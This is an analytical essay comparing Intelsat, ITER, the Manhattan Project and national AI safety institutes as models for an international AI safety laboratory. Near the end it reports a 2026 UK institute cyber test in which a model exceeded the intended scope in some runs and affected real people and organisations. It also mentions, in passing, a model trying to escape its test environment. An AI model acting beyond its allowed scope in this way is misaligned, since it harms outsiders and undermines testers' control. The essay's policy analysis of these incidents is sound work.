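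Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, eight months after the signing. Comsat had ordered the satellite before the agreement existed, so the eight months understate how long the work took. The system reached every continent in 1969, about two years later than the founders had planned.

The permanent agreement was also late. The founders wanted it in force by January 1970, but the conference to negotiate it opened only in February 1969, and delegates didn't settle the text until May 1971. The agreement took effect in February 1973, the last month its deadline allowed. The slow negotiations barely held up the engineers, because the interim agreement had no expiry date and stayed in force until the permanent one replaced it, a protection that CERN's provisional council lacked.

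### A vote in the Intelsat committee

An interim committee governed Intelsat, and each member's votes matched its share of the costs. Negotiators based the shares on forecasts of telephone traffic. Under the treaty's official list, the United States had 61.0 votes out of 100, Britain 8.4, France and Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1%, but the treaty's list is the better authority. The founders expected to spend $200 million, so the American share came to $122 million and the Vatican's 0.05% came to $100,000. The Vatican could be represented on the committee only by joining a group whose shares added up to at least 1.5%.

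If the members could not agree unanimously, they decided ordinary questions by a simple majority of votes. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. The largest member had 61.0 votes in 1964, so these decisions needed 73.5. For some urgent decisions about the early programme, including the type of satellite, budgets, contracts and launches, the margin fell to 8.5 after sixty days without agreement, which lowered the total needed to 69.5.

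Suppose the committee has to choose a type of satellite, and every member on the original list votes.

| Members in favour | Votes | Would pass an ordinary decision | Would pass an important one (73.5) | Would pass after sixty days (69.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Yes | No | No |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Yes | No | No |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
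| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | No | No | No |

The United States could therefore block important decisions but needed other members' votes to pass them. It could win an ordinary vote alone, but it needed other members present to hold a meeting, because the quorum was also 8.5 votes more than the largest member had. A united Europe could delay the choice of satellite for sixty days. After that, the extra votes the United States needed exactly equalled the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan, which it had insisted on including as a counterweight to Europe.

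The United States could veto important decisions without a majority, as long as it held more than 43.75% of the votes. To win an important vote without the largest member, the other members needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than that member's share. If the largest member held *v*% of the votes, the others held 100 − *v*, which is less than *v* + 12.5 whenever *v* is above 43.75. The founders also limited newcomers to 17% of the total, so the American share could fall only from 61.0% to 83% of that figure, or about 50.6%.

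The 1973 rules took away much of this power. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) barred any governor, as members of the new board were called, from casting more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, however few votes they had. On a board of twenty, seventeen governors could outvote the United States and two allies, so the Americans now needed a third ally to block a decision that everyone else wanted.

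Europe got much of what the Americans had promised after nearly nine years. By then the United States had secured the early decision that mattered most to it, to use satellites that stay above one point on the equator and can serve developing countries cheaply.

### ITER, the slow case

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. It began as a gesture of peace at the Geneva summit in November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to promote international work on fusion. Seven members signed the founding agreement in November 2006, and it entered into force in October 2007. The members are the European Union (through Euratom, its atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States.

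Diplomacy accounts for only part of the 21 years between the summit and the signing of the ITER agreement. Engineers from Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States began a joint design in 1988. They finished a full version ten years later, but the governments found it too expensive, so the engineers completed a cheaper design in 2001. Most of those thirteen years went on technical work, though the governments could have avoided some of it by agreeing on a budget first. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and rejoined in 2003.

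ITER's design was completed in 2001, but the agreement was not signed until 2006, mainly because negotiations were slow. New members joined, and the governments argued over costs and over where to build the reactor, which France and Japan both wanted to host. In June 2005 the members chose Cadarache, in France, and gave Japan a generous share of jobs and contracts along with related research facilities.

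ITER's delays since 2007 have been mainly in engineering. The early plan was to produce the first plasma, the extremely hot gas in which fusion happens, in 2016. Under the schedule its management presented in 2024, research operations start in 2034 and experiments with the full fusion fuel in 2039. The reactor is the first of its kind at this size, the pandemic interrupted work, and engineers had to repair faulty components, including cracked cooling pipes.

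The agreement probably made these engineering problems worse. Europe bears about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9% each. All seven deliver most of their share as finished parts instead of cash, because each wanted its own companies to learn how to make advanced components. Europe and South Korea, for instance, divided up the nine sections of the steel chamber that will hold the plasma, and the central organisation has to fit them together. Its managers can't simply switch to a better supplier when one is late, because the supplier works for a member state. A single supplier would have made mistakes too, so it's hard to say how many years the arrangement has added.

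Intelsat's founders dealt with the same national pride at lower cost. Comsat chose contractors on quality, price and delivery time, and spread work among the members only when bids were comparable. Founders of an AI institution should prefer this method and collect contributions in cash rather than equipment. A laboratory with chips from one member, a network from another and encryption from a third would have ITER's problem of making the parts fit together, and every member would wonder whether another had hidden a backdoor.

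ITER's founders made it hard for members to leave. A member other than the host can give notice of withdrawal only after ten years, and it still owes its share of the construction cost. These terms suit a machine that is useless until it is complete, but a government would be reluctant to accept them for an AI laboratory whose research plan may be obsolete in two years.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

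The philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty modelled on Intelsat in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought is a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The project would build AGI, which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. This makes it much closer to MAGIC, the proposed consortium with a monopoly on advanced AI, than to a safety laboratory. MacAskill supports the project tentatively, describes the note as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

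The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with countries that matter to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to develop the AI. Members would have to agree not to train large models elsewhere without the project's permission. Countries outside the project that accept the same restriction would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some of its models. Those that refuse would be cut off from trade in AI.

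MacAskill would give the United States 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. He would reserve 10% for countries that accept the restraint and sell the remaining 23% in stages to new members and to companies, which would get no votes. Members' votes would match their equity, so the United States could make most decisions alone. He defends this as necessary to get the United States to join, because the likely alternative is that it dominates AI without any partners.

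Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Company shares carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining 77%, the United States would have 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and could reach two-thirds of the votes alone. If all the equity carried votes, the United States and all the other founders together would have 67%, just over two-thirds.

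The allies' real protection is therefore the rule about founders. With nine founders, the United States would need five others to agree, and any four could stop it. However, this rule appears only in MacAskill's summary of the plan. His draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes and nothing else. He could easily correct this, but it shows why negotiators should calculate what each coalition can do before they sign, as the Intelsat negotiators evidently did in 1964, to a tenth of a vote.

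### When a member can copy the shared asset

Intelsat's members jointly owned a satellite, which no member could take or copy. Three months' notice of withdrawal was safe enough because a country that left also lost its say in the system. A member of an AI institution that copies a model's weights can leave and keep almost everything it joined to get, as long as it has the chips to run the model.

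MacAskill sees this danger, especially from the United States. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

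These measures would protect a model in storage quite well. They are much weaker when the model is running, because the chips normally have to work with decrypted weights. The allies would then depend on equipment in a building that American police and soldiers could enter. A shutdown switch can stop that building's computers, but it can't stop anyone from using a copy that has already left the building. The company that trained the model would also know how to train another.

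Copying Intelsat also undermines the promise to renegotiate. The Europeans accepted a weak position in 1964 because they expected to catch up, but MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that American dominance in AI might grow instead. The draft treaty nevertheless allows the permanent arrangements to wait until five years after AGI arrives or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then the United States might have all the chips it wants and no longer need its partners' money or scientists.

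The allies have more bargaining power today than Europe had in 1964. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to make its best chips, whereas in 1964 it could build satellites without foreign technology. The allies therefore seem to have good reason to insist on firm voting rights in the interim agreement, while they still have something to withhold, and not to rely on any promise of later talks.

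A safety laboratory can use more of Intelsat's agreement than an AGI project can, because it doesn't have to own model weights. Its members could own the building and computers in proportion to what they pay, as Intelsat's members owned the satellites. They could publish most safety methods, as CERN publishes its physics research, since everyone gains when another country copies a better way of controlling AI.

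Intelsat's interim agreements, as published in the UK Treaty Series, let members use inventions from jointly funded contracts royalty-free in the satellite system, but excluded inventions and data about launchers. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead. The Americans sold launches to Intelsat but kept the rocket designs secret. An AI developer could similarly keep its model's weights and let the laboratory only query the model, which is enough for much testing but not for interpretability research on the newest models.

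For that work, the founding agreement would need stricter terms on leaving than either CERN or Intelsat had. The duty to protect weights and dangerous findings should continue after membership ends, just as Intelsat's members still owed money after they left. Under Intelsat's permanent agreement, a member lost its votes as soon as its notice arrived, three months before its membership ended. An AI laboratory could cut off access to weights at the same point, though a government that planned to leave with a copy would take it before giving notice.

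## Building a secret laboratory with allies: the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. In one respect it resembles a secure AI laboratory more closely than CERN or Intelsat does, because scientists from several countries worked together on a technology that their governments badly wanted to keep secret. It is also a well-documented case of a government sharing such a technology with allies and then stopping.

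### Three years of deciding

An atomic bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and separating it is slow and expensive because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but a nuclear reactor can make it from ordinary uranium. In 1939 nobody knew how much of either material a bomb would need.

On 11 October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs met President Roosevelt to discuss a letter from Albert Einstein. Einstein warned that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs, and he believed that Germany was supporting uranium research. Roosevelt appointed a small committee. *The Manhattan Project*, the US Department of Energy's official history, records that the committee's first spending was $6,000 in February 1940 (Gosling, 2010).

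Two American reviews in 1941 did little to speed up the work. The reviewers thought a bomb impossible before 1945 and could promise no immediate use for the research. Then, in July, Washington received a draft report from the MAUD Committee, a group of senior British scientists. The committee had examined a 1940 calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham. *Crucial?*, a study of Britain's contribution, explains that the two had found a bomb would take kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. The committee estimated that ten kilograms would be enough and that a bomb could be ready in about two years.

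The MAUD report's predicted date for a bomb was about two years too early, but the report gave Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, an estimate of the uranium needed and a method to show the president. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, thought that without the MAUD work the war might well have ended before anyone dropped an atomic bomb.

| Date | Event | Months since the committee first met |
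|---|---|---|
| 21 October 1939 | Roosevelt's uranium committee meets | 0 |
| July 1941 | The draft MAUD report reaches Washington | 21 |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves Bush's report on a bomb | 27 |
| 17 September 1942 | The army puts Leslie Groves in charge | 35 |
| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants | 38 |
| Spring 1943 | The Los Alamos laboratory opens | About 42 |
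| 16 July 1945 | Scientists explode the first bomb in the Trinity test | 69 |

The Americans therefore took 38 months to commit to full-scale plants and another 31 to produce an explosion. Gosling argues that no single decision created the project and that the essential pieces were in place by January 1942. Dividing the period at that date gives 27 months before and 42 after. Anyone who proposes a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" because the original took under three years is leaving out the first 38 months, which were more than half of the total.

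### What made construction fast

Groves was an army engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction. His predecessor had put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted. Groves began acquiring it within two days of his appointment, and got the project a higher priority for scarce materials. In October 1942 he gave scientists in Chicago a week to settle the design of a reactor, telling them that even a wrong decision was better than none. He answered to a small Military Policy Committee and otherwise ran the project himself.

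The project needed priority because other war factories were competing for the same steel, copper and workers. In December 1942 the committee set out its plans in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, which the National Security Archive has published. The committee warned that without first claim on supplies, delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort. When the engineers could not get enough copper for their magnets, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury.

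The scientists also pursued several technical routes at once. In May 1942 they could not tell which of four ways of producing bomb material was best, so they recommended all four. They dropped the centrifuge in November and took the others straight to full scale. The extra routes proved useful as more than backups, because the methods for enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235) all performed worse than hoped when used alone. The electromagnetic plant kept breaking down. Gaseous diffusion, which filters uranium gas through a very fine barrier, had no usable barrier for more than a year after its approval. In 1944 Groves planned to combine the methods, so that one plant's slightly enriched uranium became the next plant's raw material. He added thermal diffusion, which the navy had kept developing although Roosevelt had excluded the navy from the project.

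Groves hired companies that already knew how to build factories. The chemical firm DuPont took charge of plutonium production for its costs plus one dollar and gave the government all its patents. Because the dangers were unknown, contractors wanted protection from lawsuits, and the Military Policy Committee recommended that the government bear every loss.

Haste caused some delays. Engineers normally test a new process in a small pilot plant, but Groves skipped that stage for much of the work. In December 1943 he had to shut down the first electromagnetic unit because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited its magnets. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

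The committee had estimated that the project would cost about $400 million in total and had a good chance of producing bombs by the first half of 1945. The date was nearly right, but by the end of the war Groves had spent about $2.2 billion, more than five times the estimate. He could stay close to the schedule because he could keep spending. Few international institutions can do the same, since each budget increase needs the consent of several finance ministries.

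The workforce peaked at roughly 130,000 in mid-1944, and about two-thirds were construction workers. Oak Ridge in Tennessee produced enriched uranium and had 75,000 residents at its height. Hanford in Washington State, a site of nearly half a million acres, produced plutonium. Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs, and university laboratories in Chicago, Berkeley and New York did much of the early research.

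Most of the money and labour went into producing fissile material, and Groves understood that the scientists' work was only one of many critical components (Goldberg 1995, *Groves and the Scientists*). A joint AI safety laboratory would be much more like Los Alamos than Oak Ridge. If developers supplied the models, its founders could avoid most of what made the Manhattan Project expensive, but a laboratory that had to train its own frontier models would also need the equivalent of Oak Ridge.

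### Secrecy inside the fence

Bush and his colleagues gave the work to the army partly because they thought it could enforce secrecy better than any other organisation, according to FAS's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt agreed on condition that Bush was certain of "absolute secrecy" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942).

Groves relied on compartmentalisation, giving each person only the secret information their task required. It worked well enough that many employees learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. Gosling thinks secrecy also sped up the project, because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics.

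Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos, wanted an exception for his scientists. Designing a bomb required nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and explosives, and a change in one part could disrupt all the others. He argued that people would solve problems faster, and catch more of each other's mistakes, if they understood the whole task. Groves reluctantly allowed a weekly meeting at which the scientific staff discussed every part of the work. In exchange, the scientists accepted a remote site, censored letters and limits on travel. Because these restrictions left them little contact with outsiders, they could talk freely to one another.

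Oppenheimer's policy was useful in the summer of 1944, when physicists found that plutonium from reactors would start a chain reaction too early for the simpler of the two bomb designs to work. Within weeks he reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. This would have been much harder if most of his staff had known nothing about implosion.

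Compartmentalisation nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that staff were storing uranium solutions without knowing that water slows neutrons, which greatly reduces the amount of uranium needed to start a chain reaction. The army had kept the physics from them for security reasons. Los Alamos sent Feynman to explain it, and the engineers changed the plant. In an AI laboratory, a technician who doesn't know that a model has tried to escape from its test environment might connect the model to the wrong network.

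### How Britain lost access

Britain had its best chance of an equal partnership in 1941. Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had told him that he didn't want to be at the mercy of any neighbour that owned a uranium plant, even one he trusted.

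A year later Britain could not find the steel or the skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Churchill and Roosevelt had reached an understanding about sharing in June 1942 but never put it in writing (International Churchill Society, 2013).

In December the Military Policy Committee considered three policies: end all exchange with Britain, share everything, or share only what the recipient could use during the war. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012) reproduces an earlier letter in which James Conant, Bush's deputy, argued that allies share military secrets only to win the war they are fighting. Britain was not going to build plants before the war ended, so knowing how to build them would not help it win.

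The committee also concluded that after a complete break, the United States would lose the help of some good scientists, and Canada might hold back uranium ore and heavy water, which some reactors need. The members thought this would slow the project without crippling it. They recommended the limited exchange, and Roosevelt approved it. Britain had handed over its most valuable contribution, the MAUD report, a year and a half earlier, without getting any written promise in return.

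In February 1943 Churchill complained in a telegram that the Americans wanted to know about British experiments while "refusing altogether any information about theirs" (*Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, 1943, published by the State Department). He sent three more messages by 20 March (State Department, *List of papers*). On 26 May he told Anderson that Roosevelt had agreed to resume exchanging information (telegram, Churchill Archives Centre, 1943). It took another twelve weeks to put the agreement in writing.

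### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the agreement on 19 August 1943. It entered into force the same day, according to the treaty record in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943), and the British government did not publish it until 1954. No parliament had to ratify it, so the two leaders avoided the long wait that CERN's founders faced. However, legislators in both countries did not know about the agreement and were free to disregard it.

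The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), as reproduced by Atomic Archive, is under 700 words long. In it, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without each other's consent. Churchill left it to the American president to decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. The agreement set different rules for different kinds of information, and the table compares these rules with the American policy they replaced.

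| Subject | American policy, December 1942 | Quebec Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The whole project | No general exchange | Complete exchange among members of the governing committee and their immediate technical advisers |
| Scientific research | Plutonium research allowed, electromagnetic research refused | Full exchange between people working on the same part |
| Large plants | Allowed for gaseous diffusion only | Special arrangements, if needed to finish the bomb sooner, with the committee's approval |
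| Bomb design | Refused | No separate rule, so treated as research |

The Combined Policy Committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada had not signed the agreement, but Churchill wanted it to have a seat because of its part in the project, according to a letter to the Canadian prime minister in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943). The committee's job was to agree on the programme of work, share out scarce materials and settle disputes over the agreement.

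The committee had no voting rule, which in practice favoured the United States because Groves still controlled the plants, the money and the guards if the committee failed to agree. *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* says that he also kept control over the exchange of information after the Quebec Agreement. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that by 1945 he was one of the committee's two secretaries.

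Researchers could exchange information only with people working on the same part of the project, so Britain had to send scientists to learn about the work. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, led the British mission, and about two dozen of its members worked at Los Alamos, including Frisch and Peierls. Gosling writes that British scientists went to every Manhattan Project facility, but according to other accounts, Groves kept them away from Hanford. Britain therefore learned a good deal about designing a bomb but much less about producing plutonium.

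Founders of an AI laboratory could copy the idea of giving researchers access only to what their tasks require and overseers access to everything. In the example of the five governments and the dangerous model, one country's interpretability team could see the weights, another's could study only the model's answers, and a small committee could see everything. This would protect the model better than sharing everything with everyone, but each government would still want its own people on the most valuable task.

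Britain's right of consent had little effect. A member that depends on its partner for everything else will rarely use its veto. The British government formally authorised the use of the bomb against Japan in 1945, as *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes. Some officials had wanted to use their position to discuss the bomb's use and postwar control with Washington. Churchill refused to let them because he cared more about close relations with the United States.

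### Klaus Fuchs and the other spies

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to America with the British mission and joined Los Alamos in 1944. Groves relied on British assurances that the mission's members were trustworthy. Fuchs worked on implosion and gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of it. After the war he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and he confessed to spying in early 1950. Brown thinks Fuchs's information explains much of how the Soviet Union was able to test an implosion bomb in 1949. Common estimates are that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

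Strict compartmentalisation would not have kept implosion, the main secret, from Fuchs, because he worked on it. It does limit what people on the edge of a project can reveal. David Greenglass, an American army machinist at Los Alamos, made parts for implosion experiments and could supply only rough sketches. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, gave away much more. Groves might have reduced the damage by cancelling Oppenheimer's weekly meetings, but that would have slowed the laboratory.

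Hall and Greenglass were American, so excluding foreigners would have stopped only some of the spying. Another Soviet agent, Donald Maclean, worked outside the laboratories, handling atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948. Founders therefore need to vet the diplomats who govern an institution as carefully as the scientists who work in it (a later section covers present security practice).

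The project's security staff did not know that they had failed to prevent espionage. In an internal history written in 1944, officials expressed confidence that they had prevented any substantial leak, according to *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014). An AI laboratory that reports no thefts of weights or methods may have excellent security, or it may have an undetected spy, as the Manhattan Project did in Klaus Fuchs.

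### Twelve years without full exchange

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, agreeing to continue full collaboration after the defeat of Japan until both countries decided to end it. Roosevelt told nobody in his government. After he died, American officials had no authenticated text and had to ask the British for a photocopy.

In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another short statement, in favour of "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought this entitled Britain to American help in building reactors, since it had given up its work at home during the war. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. Arneson's memorandum for the State Department, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes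 the dispute. The two governments could have avoided some of the quarrel by listing the subjects the statement covered.

They also found that a secret agreement is hard to amend in peacetime. Under Article 102 of the new UN Charter, members must register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. American officials feared that a revised agreement would become public and upset the UN's talks on international control of atomic energy.

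Congress then ended most sharing through the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. Senators had been considering a bill that originally offered some scientific exchange with other countries when, in February, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the project's Montreal laboratory, later went to prison. The senators renamed one section of the bill from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", and the Act's heaviest penalty for passing on restricted data was death. When a new congressional committee took up atomic policy in 1947, officials had to tell it about Britain's right of consent.

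Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb. It still had one thing the United States wanted, surplus uranium ore, because a temporary arrangement gave it half of the new supply. In January 1948 it gave up much of the ore and its right of consent. In return, the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, but they shared less than Britain wanted. British negotiators pressed for full collaboration after the Soviet test of 1949, but their hopes ended when Fuchs was exposed in February 1950.

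Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which gave President Eisenhower a strong reason to combine American and British work. Congress changed the law in 1958 to allow sharing with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, so Britain had to make that progress on its own before American help could resume. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

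### What founders of an AI laboratory can use

A peacetime government could not easily repeat what Groves did. About 3,000 people left their homes at Oak Ridge within weeks, and because the country was at war, few refused. An AI emergency might give one government similar powers over land, electricity and chips on its own territory. Those powers would not extend to its partners' territory, and using them would make that government even more dominant within the partnership.

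Everyone in the Manhattan Project also had the same goal, which made many disputes easier to settle. The committee could ask whether sharing a plant design would bring the bomb sooner. The project achieved its goal with the Trinity test, and Arneson notes that the Quebec Agreement had no other purpose. AI safety research has no equivalent of Trinity, because no single test can show that a safety method works. Founders need another way to judge requests for information, such as asking whether the information would help find or fix a named danger. They also need to set a date for members to review the answer.

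The US government, rather than contractors such as DuPont, owned the Manhattan Project's plants, materials and patents. Today private developers own the most capable AI models, so an AI laboratory would have to negotiate with them for access. Governments could still follow the 1942 contracts by promising to pay for any damage that results when a developer lets public researchers study its model. This would remove one reason for developers to refuse, though it would not protect their secrets from competitors.

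An AI laboratory should have reviewers from outside the project who may see its secrets and can stop an experiment. Its founders should not copy the way the Manhattan Project handled its own safety. In *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942), Bush said he confined questions of policy to himself and four others. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, began building the first reactor in the middle of the city without telling Groves. When Groves found out, he spent several days checking the danger with a group that included scientists from the project. In its December report, the Military Policy Committee cited a very slight chance that plutonium production could destroy all life over a large area as a reason to protect the contractors from lawsuits.

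Britain's experience also suggests that the host country's legislature should approve the promise to share, even if the technical annexes stay secret. The American ban of June 2026 on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models had a similar effect to the 1946 law and took far less time. A partner can reduce the risk of being cut off by supplying something the host will need every year, such as chips or scarce expertise, and by keeping enough research going at home to continue alone.

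## Starting with national institutes and linking them

Governments can also start by each setting up an AI safety institute under their own laws, and the institutes can then agree to share some of their work. Britain and the United States started this way in 2023, and a year later ten members held the first meeting of an international network. They avoided nearly all the bargaining over votes, sites and contributions that slowed ITER. However, a national institute can share only what companies and their home governments let it have, and that can change quickly, as Britain found in September 2026.

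### Britain's taskforce becomes an institute

In March 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots, as part of a review of foreign and defence policy. It turned the taskforce into an institute less than eight months later.

| Date | Event | Months since first proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | The government announces a taskforce | 0 |
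| 24 April 2023 | Ministers give it £100 million | 1 |
| 24 May 2023 | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 2 |
| 12 June 2023 | Sunak says the three companies will give Britain early access to models | 3 |
| 18 June 2023 | The government names Ian Hogarth as chair | 3 |
| 2 November 2023 | Sunak launches the AI Safety Institute | Nearly 8 |
| 20 May 2024 | The institute publishes test results for five models | 14 |

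The body has had four names. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and had become the "Frontier AI Taskforce" by 12 September, when the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) lists Hogarth as its chair. In a later hearing, published by UK Parliament, a committee chair remarked on the "continual name changes". In February 2025, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and gave it a team to study criminal misuse, according to its *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*.

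Because of these name changes, the founding time depends on where the count starts. Britain's taskforce had already spent months hiring staff and talking to companies by November 2023, so counting from that date makes the founding look much faster than it was. The 14 months from the first proposal to the first published results are a better guide for a government that wants answers about models.

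### Why Britain could move quickly

The taskforce belonged to an existing ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which already had a payroll, lawyers and offices. The government didn't need a treaty or an Act of Parliament to set it up. CERN's founders, by contrast, had to create an organisation that could sign contracts before they could hire an architect.

However, ministers can reorganise such a body as easily as they create it. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the ministry and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*). Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random (Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*). The institute may well gain influence from the move, but a partner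 government that had sent staff there would have had no say in the decision. This is one reason to give a multi-party institution a firmer legal basis.

Direct backing from the prime minister helped too. The taskforce reported to Sunak as well as to the technology secretary, so other departments had a reason to respond to its requests. Sunak could also ask the three chief executives for models in person. According to The Indian Express, he later recalled that they told him the pace of development had surprised even them.

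The institute depended on one politician, Sunak, but two prime ministers from the opposing party have kept it since he lost power in July 2024. In August 2025 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, dividing her time between the two jobs (UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025)).

The government also hired on special terms. Hogarth wrote in his first progress report that when he arrived, the department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. Ordinary civil service pay would not have attracted many more, so the institute advertises jobs with a "technical talent allowance" on top of the normal salary. At the top of the scale, the allowance makes up about half of the £145,000 maximum. The taskforce also paid outside specialists, such as the security company Trail of Bits, so it could begin some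 work before it had its own testers.

Finally, companies gave access voluntarily. Sunak obtained their promise of access within weeks, whereas the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The companies benefited because the institute's testers attack their models free of charge and report what they find, so developers can fix the faults before criminals discover them.

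Voluntary promises are hard to enforce, however. In 2024 a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the companies' agreement at the November summit. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*). The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised voluntary testing on similar grounds that spring (Computer Weekly, *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*). The AI Safety Institute still has no legal right to see a model, although the Ada Lovelace Institute has since called the AI Safety Institute's work "world-leading" (CEPA, *Britain sets AI safety standards*).

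### What the British institute has now

In October 2026 the government promised the institute, which had roughly 100 employees in May, another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

*UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) gives the same increase as 120 million euros. "Euros" must be a misprint for pounds, because the article converts the AI Biosecurity Lab's 100 million "euros" into $134 million, which is what £100 million was worth at the exchange rate in CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*.

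If the new £120 million is on top of the £360 million the government had already committed, the total is £480 million. The Treasury doesn't say how many years the new money covers. The £120 million is worth about $160 million, a little over 1% of the $12 billion or more that Anthropic alone spent on operations in the previous year.

The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. It publishes its testing software, Inspect, which other governments can use without asking permission, but it shares its findings much less openly.

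In a 2026 test, the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and its actions affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, as they normally did for such tests, and it ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The institute published a report on the incident on 4 August and no longer gives models internet access by default.

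American companies, including Anthropic, have had similar accidents, so this isn't evidence that the British are unusually careless. But a government that lends a model to a partner's institute takes on some of the risk of that institute's mistakes. A linking agreement should specify who pays for damage to outsiders, who must be told about it, and how soon.

### The American counterpart

The American institute also grew inside an existing organisation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a branch of the Commerce Department that has set technical standards for more than a century. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another case in which a government dropped the word "safety".

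The British increase of October 2026 alone is sixteen times CAISI's 2026 budget of about $10 million, though the increase may cover several years. But the United States can do more than CAISI's budget would allow, because CAISI can call on the Defense Department, the Energy Department's nuclear laboratories and other agencies through a joint taskforce created in November 2024.

CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI said then that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. One model can undergo several evaluations, so CAISI has not necessarily tested more models than Britain has.

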